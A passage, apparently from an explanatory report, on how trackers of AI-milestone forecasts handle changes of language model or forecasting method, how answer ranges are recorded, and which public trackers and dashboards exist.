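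A change of model is different, because whoever runs the series knows when it happened. Suppose a tracker uses a language model that answers 2040, then replaces it with one that answers 2034. A 12-month average will move six months earlier every month for a year. To a reader, this would look like growing optimism about AI, although neither model's forecast had changed. The tracker could instead put the question to both models on the day of the switch, publish the six-year gap and start a new line. The gap would still reflect both the newer model's different reasoning and the more recent news it usually draws on. Giving both models the same articles would help to separate these effects.

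The same problem affects forecasts calculated from equations. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the model behind *AI 2027* and forecast the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. Because this change reflected a better-considered assumption rather than new events, averaging forecasts from before and after the switch would mix two methods and give a date that neither supports.

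### Trackers of machine forecasts

No public tracker seems to apply a rolling average to language models' forecasts of AI milestones. Shimabukuro (2025) comes closest to a repeated series. He asked eight chatbots in October 2025, and again in December, when the "singularity" would arrive, which he defines as the moment when AI first surpasses human intelligence and improves itself. He lists the answers but doesn't average them.

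His list also shows that the way a tracker records answers can matter a lot. ChatGPT's entry for December is 2034, the earliest year in its full answer of "roughly 2034–2039". The midpoint is more than two years later. If the same answer were recorded by its first year one month and its midpoint the next, the apparent change would be larger than most real ones.

Opper has asked 50 models what year they expect AI to reach each of several levels, but only once. DeepSeek V3, for example, answered 2040 for AGI, give or take five years. Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timelines Dashboard* describes a dashboard built by Goodheart Labs that tracks forecasts over time and lets users download the data. It combines crowd and market forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi for milestones that include "weakly general AI", "general AI" and passing a Turing test.
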